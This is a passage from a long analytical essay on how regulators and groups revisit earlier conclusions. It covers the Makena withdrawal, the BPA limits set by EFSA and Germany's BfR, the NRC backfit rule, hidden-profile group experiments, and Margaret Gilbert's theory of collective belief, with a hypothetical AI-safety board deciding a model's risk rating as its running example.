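Continued sale would have made those studies harder. Once Makena was available in the United States, women there had little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and most of the second trial's American participants had joined before the approval. The committee's patient representative said that if the drug were on the market, she would "find a way to get it". The FDA estimated that a new trial would take about ten more years. Early approval can therefore hinder the research meant to check it, unless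 the trial is well advanced before sales begin.

The withdrawal took effect on the day of the announcement and also covered eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). Clinics could still use up their existing supplies.

### Bisphenol A and a limit 20,000 times lower

A drug regulator can require a trial as a condition of approval because a company wants to sell the drug. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has no such company to ask for new studies. It had to judge bisphenol A (BPA) from whatever research others had published. BPA is used in hard plastics and food-can linings, and small amounts get into food.

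EFSA expresses its conclusion on bisphenol A as a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. It set this at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006 and reaffirmed the figure in 2008 and 2010, according to *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*. In 2015 it lowered the limit to 4 micrograms per kilogram and called it temporary because the evidence had gaps.

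The Dutch health ministry soon asked EFSA to consider two newer studies, in which low doses of BPA had affected the immune systems of rats. Silano, Bolognesi and colleagues (2016) agreed in *A statement on the developmental immunotoxicity of bisphenol A (BPA)* that these added to earlier signs of harm, but EFSA did not consider the evidence robust enough to base a limit on. That year the European Commission asked for a full reassessment. EFSA first wrote a protocol for selecting and judging studies and consulted the public on it in 2017, which made it harder to choose the rules to suit the result. Its scientists then reviewed more than 800 new studies (EFSA, *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk*).

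In April 2023 EFSA lowered the limit to 0.2 nanograms, or 0.0002 micrograms. Both the old and new limits come from a dose at which an effect begins to appear in animals, converted into a human dose and divided by a safety margin. In 2015 the effect was a change in the weight of mouse kidneys. EFSA used a margin of 150, according to the British toxicity committee COT, so the human dose was about 600 micrograms:

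600 micrograms / 150 = 4 micrograms

Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, used a different effect, an increase in a type of immune cell called Th17 in the offspring of mice that had consumed BPA. These cells play a part in inflammatory diseases. The equivalent human dose was 8.2 nanograms, and the margin was 50:

8.2 nanograms / 50 = 0.16 nanograms, which EFSA rounded to 0.2

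The safety margin was therefore a third of its previous size, but the limit still fell because the starting dose was about 73,000 times lower. New measurements of how much BPA stays in human blood account for a factor of four of that drop, and the rest comes from the decision to count a change in immune cells as harm.

EFSA included an extra factor of 2 in the margin of 50 because it estimated a 57–73% probability that some other effect occurs at a lower dose. The draft it put out for public consultation had proposed a limit of 0.04 nanograms (*EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees*), and the final figure was five times that.

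### A disagreement on the record

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which deals with BPA because it can leach from medicine packaging, rejected the new limit. The two agencies' founding laws oblige them to resolve any serious scientific disagreement between them or publish a joint document explaining it. They met in November 2022, failed to agree and published the document, EMA (2023).

EFSA and the EMA agreed that BPA had increased Th17 cells in mice. The EMA objected that nobody had shown that this increase made the mice ill, let alone people. It wanted direct evidence that the increase was a step in the development of a disease. EFSA accepted that there was no direct causal link to one common type of allergy, but thought that the research as a whole connected Th17 cells to conditions such as psoriasis and some forms of asthma. The EMA also cited a large American research programme that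 had found no immune damage at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme hadn't measured Th17 cells in mice.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) made similar objections and calculated its own limit in BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023). It also disagreed about how to convert a mouse's dose into a human one. EFSA multiplied by 0.0155, whereas the BfR's middle estimate was 0.56. The difference is large enough to matter even to someone who accepts the Th17 evidence. EFSA's 8.2 nanograms corresponds to about 530 nanograms in a mouse, so with the German conversion and EFSA's safety margin the limit would be

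530 × 0.56 / 50 = 5.9 nanograms

This is about thirty times EFSA's limit. The BfR did not accept the Th17 evidence and based its limit of 200 nanograms on lower sperm counts in rats. That is a thousand times EFSA's new limit but a twentieth of the 2015 limit, so the BfR also thought the old conclusion needed to change.

The choice between the two limits made a large practical difference. In 2015 EFSA had estimated that adults took in 100 to 400 nanograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day from food, which is 500 to 2,000 times its new limit but between half and twice the limit of the German BfR. Nearly everybody was consuming too much by EFSA's limit, but it was uncertain whether they were by the BfR's, particularly as the estimate was old and people's intake had probably fallen.

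The agencies disagreed about what a study has to show, so more studies of the same kind would not have settled the argument. The EMA usually judges a particular medicine using standardised studies from its manufacturer, while EFSA was weighing everything published about a chemical already in the food supply. In a perspective titled *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, scientists sided with EFSA and welcomed its use of independent academic research. But the BfR's complaint that laboratories have no standard way to count Th17 cells is fair, because a limit for a whole continent depends on the count.

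Six of the 24 people named on EFSA's 2016 statement were also named on its final 2023 opinion. That opinion based a limit on an immune effect, which EFSA had declined to do in 2016, so having taken the earlier position evidently didn't prevent them from changing it. They also didn't face a difficulty that the FDA's drug centre had, because EFSA only advises and the European Commission decides what companies may sell. In December 2024 the Commission banned BPA from most materials that touch food, giving manufacturers of most products 18 months to comply. People therefore went on using many of these products for about three years after EFSA's warning.

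### Nuclear plants and the backfit rule

In nuclear power, the cost of changing a conclusion is far more visible, since it may mean rebuilding part of a working plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "backfit" for a new requirement on a plant it has already licensed. Under the version of its backfit rule adopted in 1988, the NRC must normally show before imposing a backfit that the change would substantially increase safety or security and that the increase would justify the cost.

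Suppose that a plant with 20 years left to run has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. A new safety system would halve the chance. Its expected benefit is

1/100,000 × 1/2 × 20 years × $20 billion = $2 million

If the system costs $30 million, the NRC can't require it on these grounds, even if it would require the same system in a new plant. New evidence about earthquakes could change this only if it raised the estimated chance of an accident about fifteenfold.

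The NRC can skip the cost test if a plant doesn't comply with its licence or existing rules, if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the commission is redefining adequate protection. A federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it seemed to let costs influence that definition. The commission has never defined adequate protection as a single number, so whether the cost test applies largely depends on whether its staff describe a problem as a failure of adequate protection or as an opportunity to make an adequate plant safer.

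The rule protects owners who invested relying on an earlier approval, and it prevents regulators from demanding expensive changes of little value. It also favours the original finding, because the NRC has to justify departing from what it approved before. Makena's approval had no such advantage, since the FDA asked whether it would approve the drug today. A presidential order in May 2025 told the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months, so the 1988 wording may no longer be current.

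An NRC employee who thinks the agency has got a safety question wrong can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who did not work on the original decision reviews it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats. The panel advises a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel and the senior managers disagreed with him, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Unlike Leon Ray, who wrote memos about the shuttle's boosters, Peck got an answer from people who had not made the original finding, but the agency's own managers still made the final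 decision.

### Reviews every ten years

Many other countries also require a periodic safety review, whether or not anyone has found a fault. European Union law requires the operator of a nuclear plant to reassess its safety at least every ten years, and guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends the same interval. The operator compares the whole plant, including its design, the condition of its equipment, its record and its management, with current standards. It then proposes improvements, and the regulator decides whether they are enough.

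The United States licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. The renewal review concentrates on whether the owner can manage ageing parts, and does not reassess most of the original design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defends this approach by saying that it inspects plants continuously and can act on a problem at once, without waiting for a ten-yearly review. But inspectors mostly check a plant against its existing licence, and may have no reason to ask whether the NRC would still license that design.

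Cost matters under both systems. In Britain, an operator must make an improvement unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it could probably refuse the $30 million safety system too. If the system cost $3 million and its benefit were worth $2 million, the NRC still couldn't require it under the cost test, but a British operator would struggle to refuse it. The two systems also treat uncertainty differently, because the British operator must show that the cost is out of proportion, while the American regulator must show that the benefit is large enough. Neither can do so if it can't estimate the benefit.

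One weakness of periodic reviews is that an operator carrying out its third or fourth review of a plant that has never had a serious accident could easily approach that review as the Nimrod's engineers approached their safety case.

| | Makena | BPA | US backfit rule | Periodic safety review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A required trial, then a proposal from the drug centre | A request from the European Commission | A new requirement from the regulator | A date |
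| Who has to prove their case | The manufacturer, that the drug works | Nobody formally; EFSA weighs the evidence | The regulator, that the change is worth its cost, with exceptions | The operator, that the plant is still safe enough |
| Who reviews the old finding | The centre that made it; other officials decide | The same agency, with some of the same scientists | The same agency | The operator, then the regulator |
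| Does use continue? | Yes, for four years after the failed trial | Yes, until the Commission acts | Usually, unless the danger is urgent | Usually |

In all these systems the old conclusion normally stays in force during the review, so a slow procedure favours whoever benefits from that conclusion. Covis could keep selling Makena while the FDA arranged a hearing, even though the company had the burden of proof. A rule that suspended sales as soon as a required trial failed would have removed that advantage, at the risk of taking a useful drug from patients because of one bad trial.

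## What do experiments show about groups that receive new evidence?

Experiments can show how often groups handle new evidence well, because researchers decide what each member knows, give dozens of groups the same problem and count how many get it right. Inquiries into disasters can't show this because they begin with groups that failed.

### Facts that nobody puts together

Much of this research uses a design called the hidden profile, in which the best option looks inferior to each member of a group until they combine what they know. Suppose three Larkfield managers meet to decide whether the rating for a new model, L7, should stay "low". All three know that volunteers rarely made progress with L7 and that the filter passed its latest check. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't: a customer bypassed the filter, the logs were off for a month, or better tools improved L7's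 results. If all five facts matter equally, each manager sees two reasons to keep the rating and only one to raise it, but the group has three reasons to raise it.

If they vote at once, "low" wins by three to none. Giving confident people more votes wouldn't help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes this point with a similar example about three people judging a suspect. A bare count of opinions, such as the one Anthropic published from its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, has the same weakness.

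Discussion ought to solve the problem, but a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. If each manager has an even chance of mentioning any fact she knows, the chances are:

A fact that all three know: 1 − (1/2)³ = 88%

A fact that only one knows: 1/2 = 50%

All three worrying facts: (1/2)³ = 13%

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four psychology students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each of his rivals had four. In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member was given only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had all the facts, and they had been warned that their information might differ, but only 18% of these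 groups chose A.

Discussion made the error slightly worse. When the facts led most members to prefer the same rival, 61% of the students favoured him before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. The seven groups that chose the best candidate even though the facts were scattered among members had all started with at least two members who preferred him.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts, according to Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. But in Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, where people could make notes for the discussion, 23 of 44 groups picked the right candidate for a university post.

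### Hearing the evidence and using it

Members' failure to share facts is only part of the problem, and a good chair could fix that part. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested ways to encourage sharing in 281 online groups of five American adults, who had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and the rest had GPT-4o, an AI model that encouraged quiet members to speak and kept track of the pros and cons.

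Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those without help. But the groups with the AI made no better decisions. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without help, a gap that chance could explain. Based on a simple count of the good and bad points they had mentioned, 63% of the groups with the AI should have chosen the best city, so many had enough evidence to identify it but chose another.

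Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found the same thing in people working alone. They gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion that contained every fact. Most readers still missed the best candidate, because they judged new facts by how well they fitted an existing preference. Thiokol's engineers had likewise told NASA about their doubts before Challenger's launch. Minutes recording that a safety board's members "considered" a finding are weak evidence that it could have changed their minds.

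### What like-minded groups ask to read

A review also depends on what evidence the group looks for. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2000) had groups make a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in, and then choose further material to read from one-sentence summaries that showed which side each item supported. The more members had favoured the same option at the start, the more strongly the group preferred material that agreed with it. The same was true of managers in a second experiment. In a third, like-minded groups made more one-sided choices than their members' separate requests would predict, and divided groups made less one-sided choices than predicted.

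Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* that confirmation bias appears even after a preliminary group decision. If so, Larkfield's analysts might start looking for evidence that supports a draft rating as soon as they agree on it, months before anyone signs it.

People defending a position can sometimes use opposing evidence to anticipate objections. In *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) tested whether like-minded groups do this. Trainee sergeants at a German naval college, in 44 groups, discussed whether Germany should have a professional army. School students, in 41 groups, discussed shortening their schooling by a year. Some groups expected to write an essay defending their decision, and others expected to answer objections to it. All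 could request any of ten articles, five on each side.

The sergeants asked for an average of 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones, whether they expected to defend their decision or answer objections to it. The students favoured supporting articles only if they had to defend their decision, and those who had to answer objections asked for roughly equal numbers of each. Confidence explained the difference in a further experiment, where moderately confident groups adapted to the task and very confident ones kept favouring supporting articles.

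A board that expects METR to attack its report might therefore look harder for weaknesses, unless its members are already sure of the answer. It is less clear what they would do with the weaknesses they found, because the sergeants and students only marked titles on a form and the experiment ended before they read anything.

### Real and appointed dissent

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose the best candidate, so in some groups they arranged the facts to divide members between two inferior ones. Only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's facts favoured the same inferior candidate. But the facts didn't always produce the intended preferences, so this was a poor test of whether disagreement helps.

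Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, ran a better one. They asked students individually which of four candidates an airline should hire as a pilot, then used the answers to put together groups of three. They analysed 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
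| Scattered facts; all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Scattered facts; members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Scattered facts; members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

The groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for those that agreed. The evidence that groups benefit from having one member who was right is much stronger than the evidence that they benefit from disagreement when everyone is wrong. If disagreement of that second kind made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would still appear about one time in 23.

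Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours, hoping to gain the benefit of dissent on demand. Older reviews found that such techniques improved decisions, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the orderly procedure might explain the improvement. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 review that found no robust benefit for hidden profiles.

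Coffeng and colleagues then tested a related method on 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who met in groups of three to choose a manager. In some groups, each member drew a card showing which candidate to argue for. Other groups filled in a table of pros and cons, and the rest had no method. Of the 21 groups that used a method and reached a decision, three chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups without one. The groups with a method nevertheless felt they had weighed the pros and cons better. Across all groups, confidence in the decision was unrelated to whether it was right.

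Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups with assigned advocates discussed more facts, both those that everyone knew and those that only one member knew, but did not make better decisions.

A real objection may carry more weight because it is evidence in itself. Say Larkfield's managers are 80% sure that the risk from L7 is low, which is odds of 4 to 1. They know that one of their analysts would object six times in ten if the risk were higher, but only one time in ten if it were low. When she objects, the odds become

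4 × 1 : 1 × 6 = 4 : 6, or a 40% chance that the risk is low

That is before she has given any reasons. An appointed critic would object regardless of the risk, so the managers should stay at 80% unless her arguments persuade them.

This advantage depends on how colleagues interpret the objection. Of the 16 Dutch groups in which exactly one person preferred the best candidate, only two (13%) chose that candidate, compared with 62% of similar student groups. The students knew that each of them held some unique facts, and they had no fixed time limit. The board members had 15 minutes, and nobody had told them that their information differed. They may have put a colleague's disagreement down to taste instead of asking what she had read.

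### Escalation of commitment

Members of a hidden-profile experiment arrive with private first impressions, whereas a company reviewing a safety assessment already has a conclusion on record, which the reviewers may have signed. Reviewers who signed it may be prone to escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it.

In a classic 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played executives dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first and then learned that it had done badly. In the next round, they gave it more money than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. By analogy, the executives who rated L2 "low" might be slower to change the rating than their successors.

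A group could escalate more or less than one person would. Its members can share the blame for a mistake, which makes it easier to admit, but they can also reassure one another that there was no mistake. Collins, in his notes *Group decision making*, says that groups are more likely to escalate. He also warns that many of the observations he lists about groups come from single studies, so this is weak support for a rule about who may review an assessment. People who signed the earlier conclusion can also change their minds, as the scientists who worked on both of EFSA's opinions on BPA did.

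### From the laboratory to a safety board

The reliance on students matters less than one might expect. The Dutch participants made decisions in groups as part of their work, yet only 19% of the groups that reached a decision chose correctly, about the same as the students in 1985. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which groups chose the inferior option most of the time, even though the experiment paid participants according to their choice and made sure that they all wanted the same things from it.

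Familiarity between members may matter more. Most of these experiments used strangers, whereas safety board members usually know one another. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports an experiment in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When the clues were divided among the members, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew while the strangers tended to add up their opinions.

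A safety board also has more time, so it can adjourn, look up a test result or order a new test. The students and the Dutch board members had to hand back their information before the discussion and rely on memory. Access to the facts isn't a complete remedy, however, since participants in the American online experiment could see their information on the screen throughout.

The failure rates themselves don't carry over. Researchers design hidden profiles so that the facts everyone knows point the wrong way, and in ordinary work these facts presumably point the right way more often than not. If one decision in ten were a hidden profile, and a board did as well as the students of 1985 on both kinds of problem, it would be right

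0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 18% = 77% of the time

Nobody knows the real proportion for safety assessments. It may be higher for novel technology, because the most worrying fact about a new model could well be something a single tester noticed last week.

The experiments also have a known right answer, which the researchers usually define by counting good and bad points of equal weight. In a safety assessment, one fact can outweigh all the others, as a gap in the biological filters outweighs several good scores. A board may recognise a single alarming fact more quickly than a slight majority of minor ones. But its members can disagree about how much that fact matters, and nobody can tell them the right answer at the end of the meeting.

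Using AI systems as reviewers wouldn't necessarily avoid these problems. Researchers now give hidden profiles to groups of AI agents, and one such study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), found that the groups failed systematically when information was divided among their members. *Consilience* (2026) warns that deliberating agents can amplify one another's errors or settle too early on a persuasive wrong answer. If Larkfield asked several copies of L7 to review its report, they would probably also share many blind spots.

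The largest difference is that nobody in these experiments had a career at stake. The students had no reason to withhold a fact about an invented pilot. An employee who knows that the logs were off for a month may also know that she or her manager was at fault. Asking everyone in turn for their information works only if they are willing to share it.

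## What does it take for a group to give up a belief held by joint commitment?

In the experiments, a group's view was whatever its members chose at the end of the discussion, so the researchers didn't need to ask what makes a view the group's own. But the answer affects how a group can give up a view. If a group believes whatever most of its members believe, its belief changes once enough of them change their minds. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued since the 1980s that the group's belief can survive even then, because the members have bound one another to it.

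### Why counting heads isn't enough

Gilbert argues against the summative account, on which a group believes something when all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives Anthony Quinton's 1975 paper "Social Objects" as an example. More complex versions add conditions, for example that everyone knows how many members share the belief.

In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Gilbert argued that when people say what a group believes, they ordinarily mean something other than that its members personally believe it. Gilbert and Pilchman give an example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees for the same reason. When they run into Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him that she and Joe think it's a lovely day. She seems to be right,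 even if she and Joe both privately find it too hot.

Shared opinion isn't enough either. Suppose all the members of a gardening club think their chairman is a bore, and each knows the others think so, but nobody has ever mentioned it. A member who praises his conversation may be insincere, but she hasn't let the others down.

A defender of the summative account could reply that Joe and Karen were only being polite, even when Karen said "we". Gilbert answers that if Joe then said to Fred, "Awful, isn't it?", Karen could fairly object that he had just agreed with her. *Remarks on collective belief* (1994) concentrates on this kind of offended rebuke, which Gilbert thinks makes sense only if speaker and hearer have already undertaken something together.

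### From formation to cancellation

Gilbert argues that people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it "as a body". They must speak and act so that together they resemble, as far as they can, a single person who believes it.

Unless they have some special arrangement, the members of a group need everyone's agreement to cancel a joint commitment. They create that commitment when all of them openly express their readiness to commit the whole group. A personal commitment is simpler. If Jake decides to go to the shop, he ought to go unless he changes his mind, which he can do without asking anyone.

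Three friends, Ruth, Tom and Priya, have just lost a pub quiz to the same rivals for the fifth week running. Ruth says the rivals must be looking up answers on their phones. Tom says, "Obviously." Priya has her doubts but wants to go home, so she says, "Must be." All three have now openly let this stand as the team's view. Priya's motive makes no difference, and the belief would be just as much the team's if Ruth had spoken out of spite and Tom hadn't thought about it.

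The next week the landlord asks what the team makes of its rivals. If Priya answers that they're simply good at quizzes, she breaks an obligation to Ruth and Tom, who are then entitled to rebuke her, though they may decide not to. The obligation isn't specifically moral, and she may have a stronger reason to break it, since the accusation of cheating could be unfair. She can avoid breaking it by saying, "Personally, I doubt that they cheat," because she is then speaking for herself.

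Some beliefs restrict what members do as well as what they say. If the three also believe, as a team, that nobody should bring a phone to a quiz, Priya has to leave hers at home.

Now Priya learns that the rivals' best player leaves his phone in his car. She changes her own mind, but she can't change the team's on her own. She can reopen the question by telling the others about the phone and asking whether the rivals really cheated. If Tom says, "I suppose not," and Ruth agrees that the rivals are just better, the three have dropped their old belief and formed a new one. They could also agree to have no view. But if Ruth insists that the rivals cheated, the commitment stands, even though Priya and Tom no longer want it.

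A prior arrangement can change this. If the friends had agreed that Ruth speaks for the team, she could change its belief alone, and Tom might not know it had changed. Gilbert calls such arrangements "authorizing" commitments. An agreement to decide by majority vote would let Tom and Priya overrule Ruth.

Without an arrangement of this kind, larger groups will find it harder to give up a belief. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of being ready to drop it. The chance that all of them are ready is

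For 3 members: 0.9³ = 73%

For 14 members: 0.9¹⁴ = 23%

Forming the belief also required everyone's agreement, so requiring it for every change favours whatever position the group already has, including having none. In practice, giving up a belief tends to be harder than forming it. People often agree to a remark because nothing depends on it yet, and by the time somebody wants to withdraw it, another member may have repeated it to the landlord.

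### Scientists and outsiders

In a 2000 essay, Gilbert applied the account to scientific change. Scientists in the same field talk about their work, so they form collective beliefs. Each of them then owes it to the others not to question those beliefs, and one who does risks anything from mild reproach to ostracism. According to Gilbert, this can discourage scientists from pursuing their own doubts and incline them to ignore evidence against the group's view. An outsider has joined in few or none of these commitments and is therefore freer to challenge the beliefs.

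The step from obligation to ignoring evidence needs more support than the rest of Gilbert's argument. Priya's commitment restricted what she could say on the team's behalf, but she was still free to think about the phones. To conclude that joint commitments lead scientists to overlook evidence, Gilbert must also show that people tend to stop pursuing thoughts they would have trouble voicing. This psychological claim is plausible, but her analysis of how people use the word "we" can't establish it.

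Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, argue that these obligations can hinder scientists from producing new ideas and judging them fairly. This might help explain what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the long periods in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework and seldom question it. Their main example is the community of physicists who work on string theory, a candidate for a fundamental theory of physics. They find that joint commitment explains well several features of this community that the physicist Lee Smolin had described in a critical book. But a good fit with one observer's description of one community is limited support for their argument, particularly if another explanation would fit too.

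In *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change* (2017), the philosopher of science Line Edslev Andersen restates an argument from her earlier paper on a sociologist's history of a famous mathematical proof. She thinks Gilbert's explanation is hard to test because the historical evidence is hard to interpret. She also proposes a simpler explanation for the success of outsiders. Training teaches scientists to see problems in a certain way, so people with different training have an advantage when a problem calls for a different way of seeing it.

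The two explanations make different predictions about, for example, a physicist who moves into biology and spends two years discussing the field's central ideas with her new colleagues. If outsiders succeed because they are free of commitments, she should gradually lose her advantage as she joins in her colleagues' commitments, but if they succeed because of their training, she should keep much of that advantage. A historian would struggle to tell the explanations apart, though, because those two years would also teach her to think more like a biologist.

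Gilbert replied that collective beliefs arise from ordinary conversation and teaching, so it would be strange if scientists had none. She added that these beliefs might explain why some personal convictions become so entrenched. Andersen accepted both points. However, Gilbert's examples of how easily such beliefs form came from small groups, such as a teacher and a student, while the argument about scientific change concerned entire communities.

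Andersen thinks a whole scientific community rarely has a collective belief in Gilbert's sense. Her best candidate comes from a conference that the US National Institutes of Health held in 1994 on diagnosing and treating ulcers, after researchers had proposed that bacteria caused them. A panel of fourteen heard 22 researchers with differing views, took comments from the audience and wrote a consensus statement. The panel members probably didn't all agree with every sentence, but they let it stand as the panel's view, and Andersen finds it plausible that most of the wider research community tacitly did the same. Such conferences are rare, though. The statement was also presented as a "snapshot in time", so scientists who later found contrary evidence had little reason to feel bound by it.

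Outside such conferences, it's unclear why a community would commit itself. If the evidence has already convinced nearly everyone, the community already shares the belief in the ordinary, summative sense. The philosopher Kristina Rolin suggests that scientists might have a motive because they rely on many assumptions they couldn't defend themselves, and a joint commitment would oblige the relevant experts to defend these if somebody challenged them. Andersen doubts that a whole community would take on such obligations for a mere assumption, or that it could work out which assumptions to choose. She also points out that scientists would resist evidence against a widely used belief even without a commitment, because so much other work depends on it. Any further resistance due to joint commitment would be hard to detect.

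She also argues that if Gilbert is right and such beliefs are everywhere, scientists would be jointly committed to norms of good research as well, including a norm of sharing contrary evidence with colleagues. A scientist who finds such evidence must break one commitment or the other, and nothing in the theory shows that the scientist will keep quiet.

The conflict may be less sharp than Andersen suggests, because Gilbert allows members to speak for themselves. A scientist could publish a result as her own finding, without claiming to state the view of the field, and break neither commitment. But this reply doesn't help Gilbert much, because if a scientist can publish contrary evidence just by presenting it as her own, the commitment does little to prevent change.

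Alban Bouvier raises a different difficulty in *Passive Consensus and Active Commitment in the Sciences* (2010). Joint commitment requires common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows that everyone has expressed readiness to commit, and knows that the others know it. Three friends at a table can easily meet this condition. After examining the discovery of the ulcer bacterium, the Copenhagen school of quantum mechanics and the Austrian school of economics, Bouvier argues that it is hard to meet even in the weak form that Gilbert uses. He wants to distinguish several kinds of joint commitment, and seriously doubts that the implicit kind is possible.

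Gilbert could answer part of this by appealing to authorizing commitments, since members who have agreed to let a leader speak for them needn't know everything the leader says. But they would still have to know about the original agreement, and few scientific fields have ever made one. If Bouvier is right, many apparent commitments may be only passive consensus, in which people happen to agree but have promised one another nothing, so a field could change its view one scientist at a time.

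### Evidence and obligation

*Paradigm Shifts and Group Belief Change* (2024) questions whether joint commitment, even where it exists, is the main constraint on changing a group's belief. The chapter argues that groups should revise their beliefs chiefly according to the weight of the evidence before them, and draws on Kuhn's account of how crises in science arise and end.

This is compatible with much of what Gilbert says. A group can have every reason to revise its view while each member still has some reason not to be the first to say so. The phone in the car determines whether the quiz team has reason to drop its belief, but whether Priya may contradict the others in front of the landlord depends on what she owes them. The chapter's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that joint commitment explains why scientific communities change slowly, since they may also be slow because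 the new evidence is still weak.

Kuhn thought some resistance to change was useful. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, identifies the commitments of normal science with Gilbert's collective beliefs, but rejects the conclusion that they obstruct knowledge. Scientists who take a framework for granted can study narrow problems in enough detail to find results that the framework can't explain. They may ignore these anomalies at first, then try to fit them in. If the anomalies persist, the scientists begin to question the framework. Gaboardi also suggests that commitment is strongest for the ideas on which the group's existence depends, which would explain why a field can take decades to abandon a central theory even though it can correct a measurement in a week.

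### Belief or acceptance?

Several philosophers agree that Gilbert has described something real but call it acceptance rather than belief. They draw on L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between feeling that something is true and adopting it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not it feels true. A scientist can accept a hypothesis while she works out how to test it, without yet believing it. Later writers mostly dropped Cohen's appeal to feelings. On their version, belief aims at truth, responds to evidence and can't be formed at will, whereas acceptance is voluntary and serves practical goals.

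One of Gilbert's own cases, retold in Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015), looks like acceptance on this definition. Roz thinks that war is never justified. Mark insists that a defensive war is justifiable, and Roz says, "Yes, indeed," to avoid an argument. According to Gilbert, the two now collectively believe that a defensive war is justifiable, although Roz doesn't think it's true, Mark may not either, and neither agreed to it because of any evidence.

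Whether a group believes a claim or merely accepts it affects when the group ought to change its position. If the quiz team believes that its rivals cheat, the phone in the car is a reason to drop the idea, however comforting it is. If the team merely accepts the idea, perhaps to keep up its spirits, the phone is a reason to drop it only if the idea no longer comforts the team.

Gilbert replies that her critics are looking at the members' reasons when they should look at the group's. She imagines an alliance of three states that believes it can achieve its goal by bombing another country. Each government now wants the bombing to stop for its own private reasons. When the delegates meet, one asks whether the bombing will really work. Another answers that, given their opponent, it could just as easily have the opposite effect, and the others agree. The alliance thus gives up its belief for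 a reason that bears on whether the belief is true, even though the governments had private motives.

Gilbert and Pilchman also argue that acceptance is the wrong label for group belief. In their example, six strangers are in a train compartment when one remarks that it's too stuffy, and the rest agree. By joining in this belief they become a group, if only a slight one. Nobody can accept something unless they themselves decide to, but this group didn't exist beforehand, so it can't have decided anything.

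This argument depends on the group existing before it can accept anything. A critic could answer that the strangers become a group and accept the claim in the same act, much as two people become a married couple by marrying. The argument is also less clear in the ordinary case of an existing committee, though Gilbert and Pilchman think that there too the members can establish the group's belief without the group first deciding to have it.

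Gilbert and Pilchman discuss a couple, Fran and Trudy, who agree that they need to believe their future is bright. Gilbert argues that the couple doesn't yet have this belief, because one of them must still say that the future is bright and the other must agree. The philosopher Raul Hakli replies that this last step requires nothing special, so the couple can form the belief at will, which no individual can do. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that the conversation could still go wrong, but they don't press the point. Philosophers developed the concepts of belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, and what groups do may not fit either concept. In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), Gilbert also held that a different phenomenon better deserves the name "collective acceptance".

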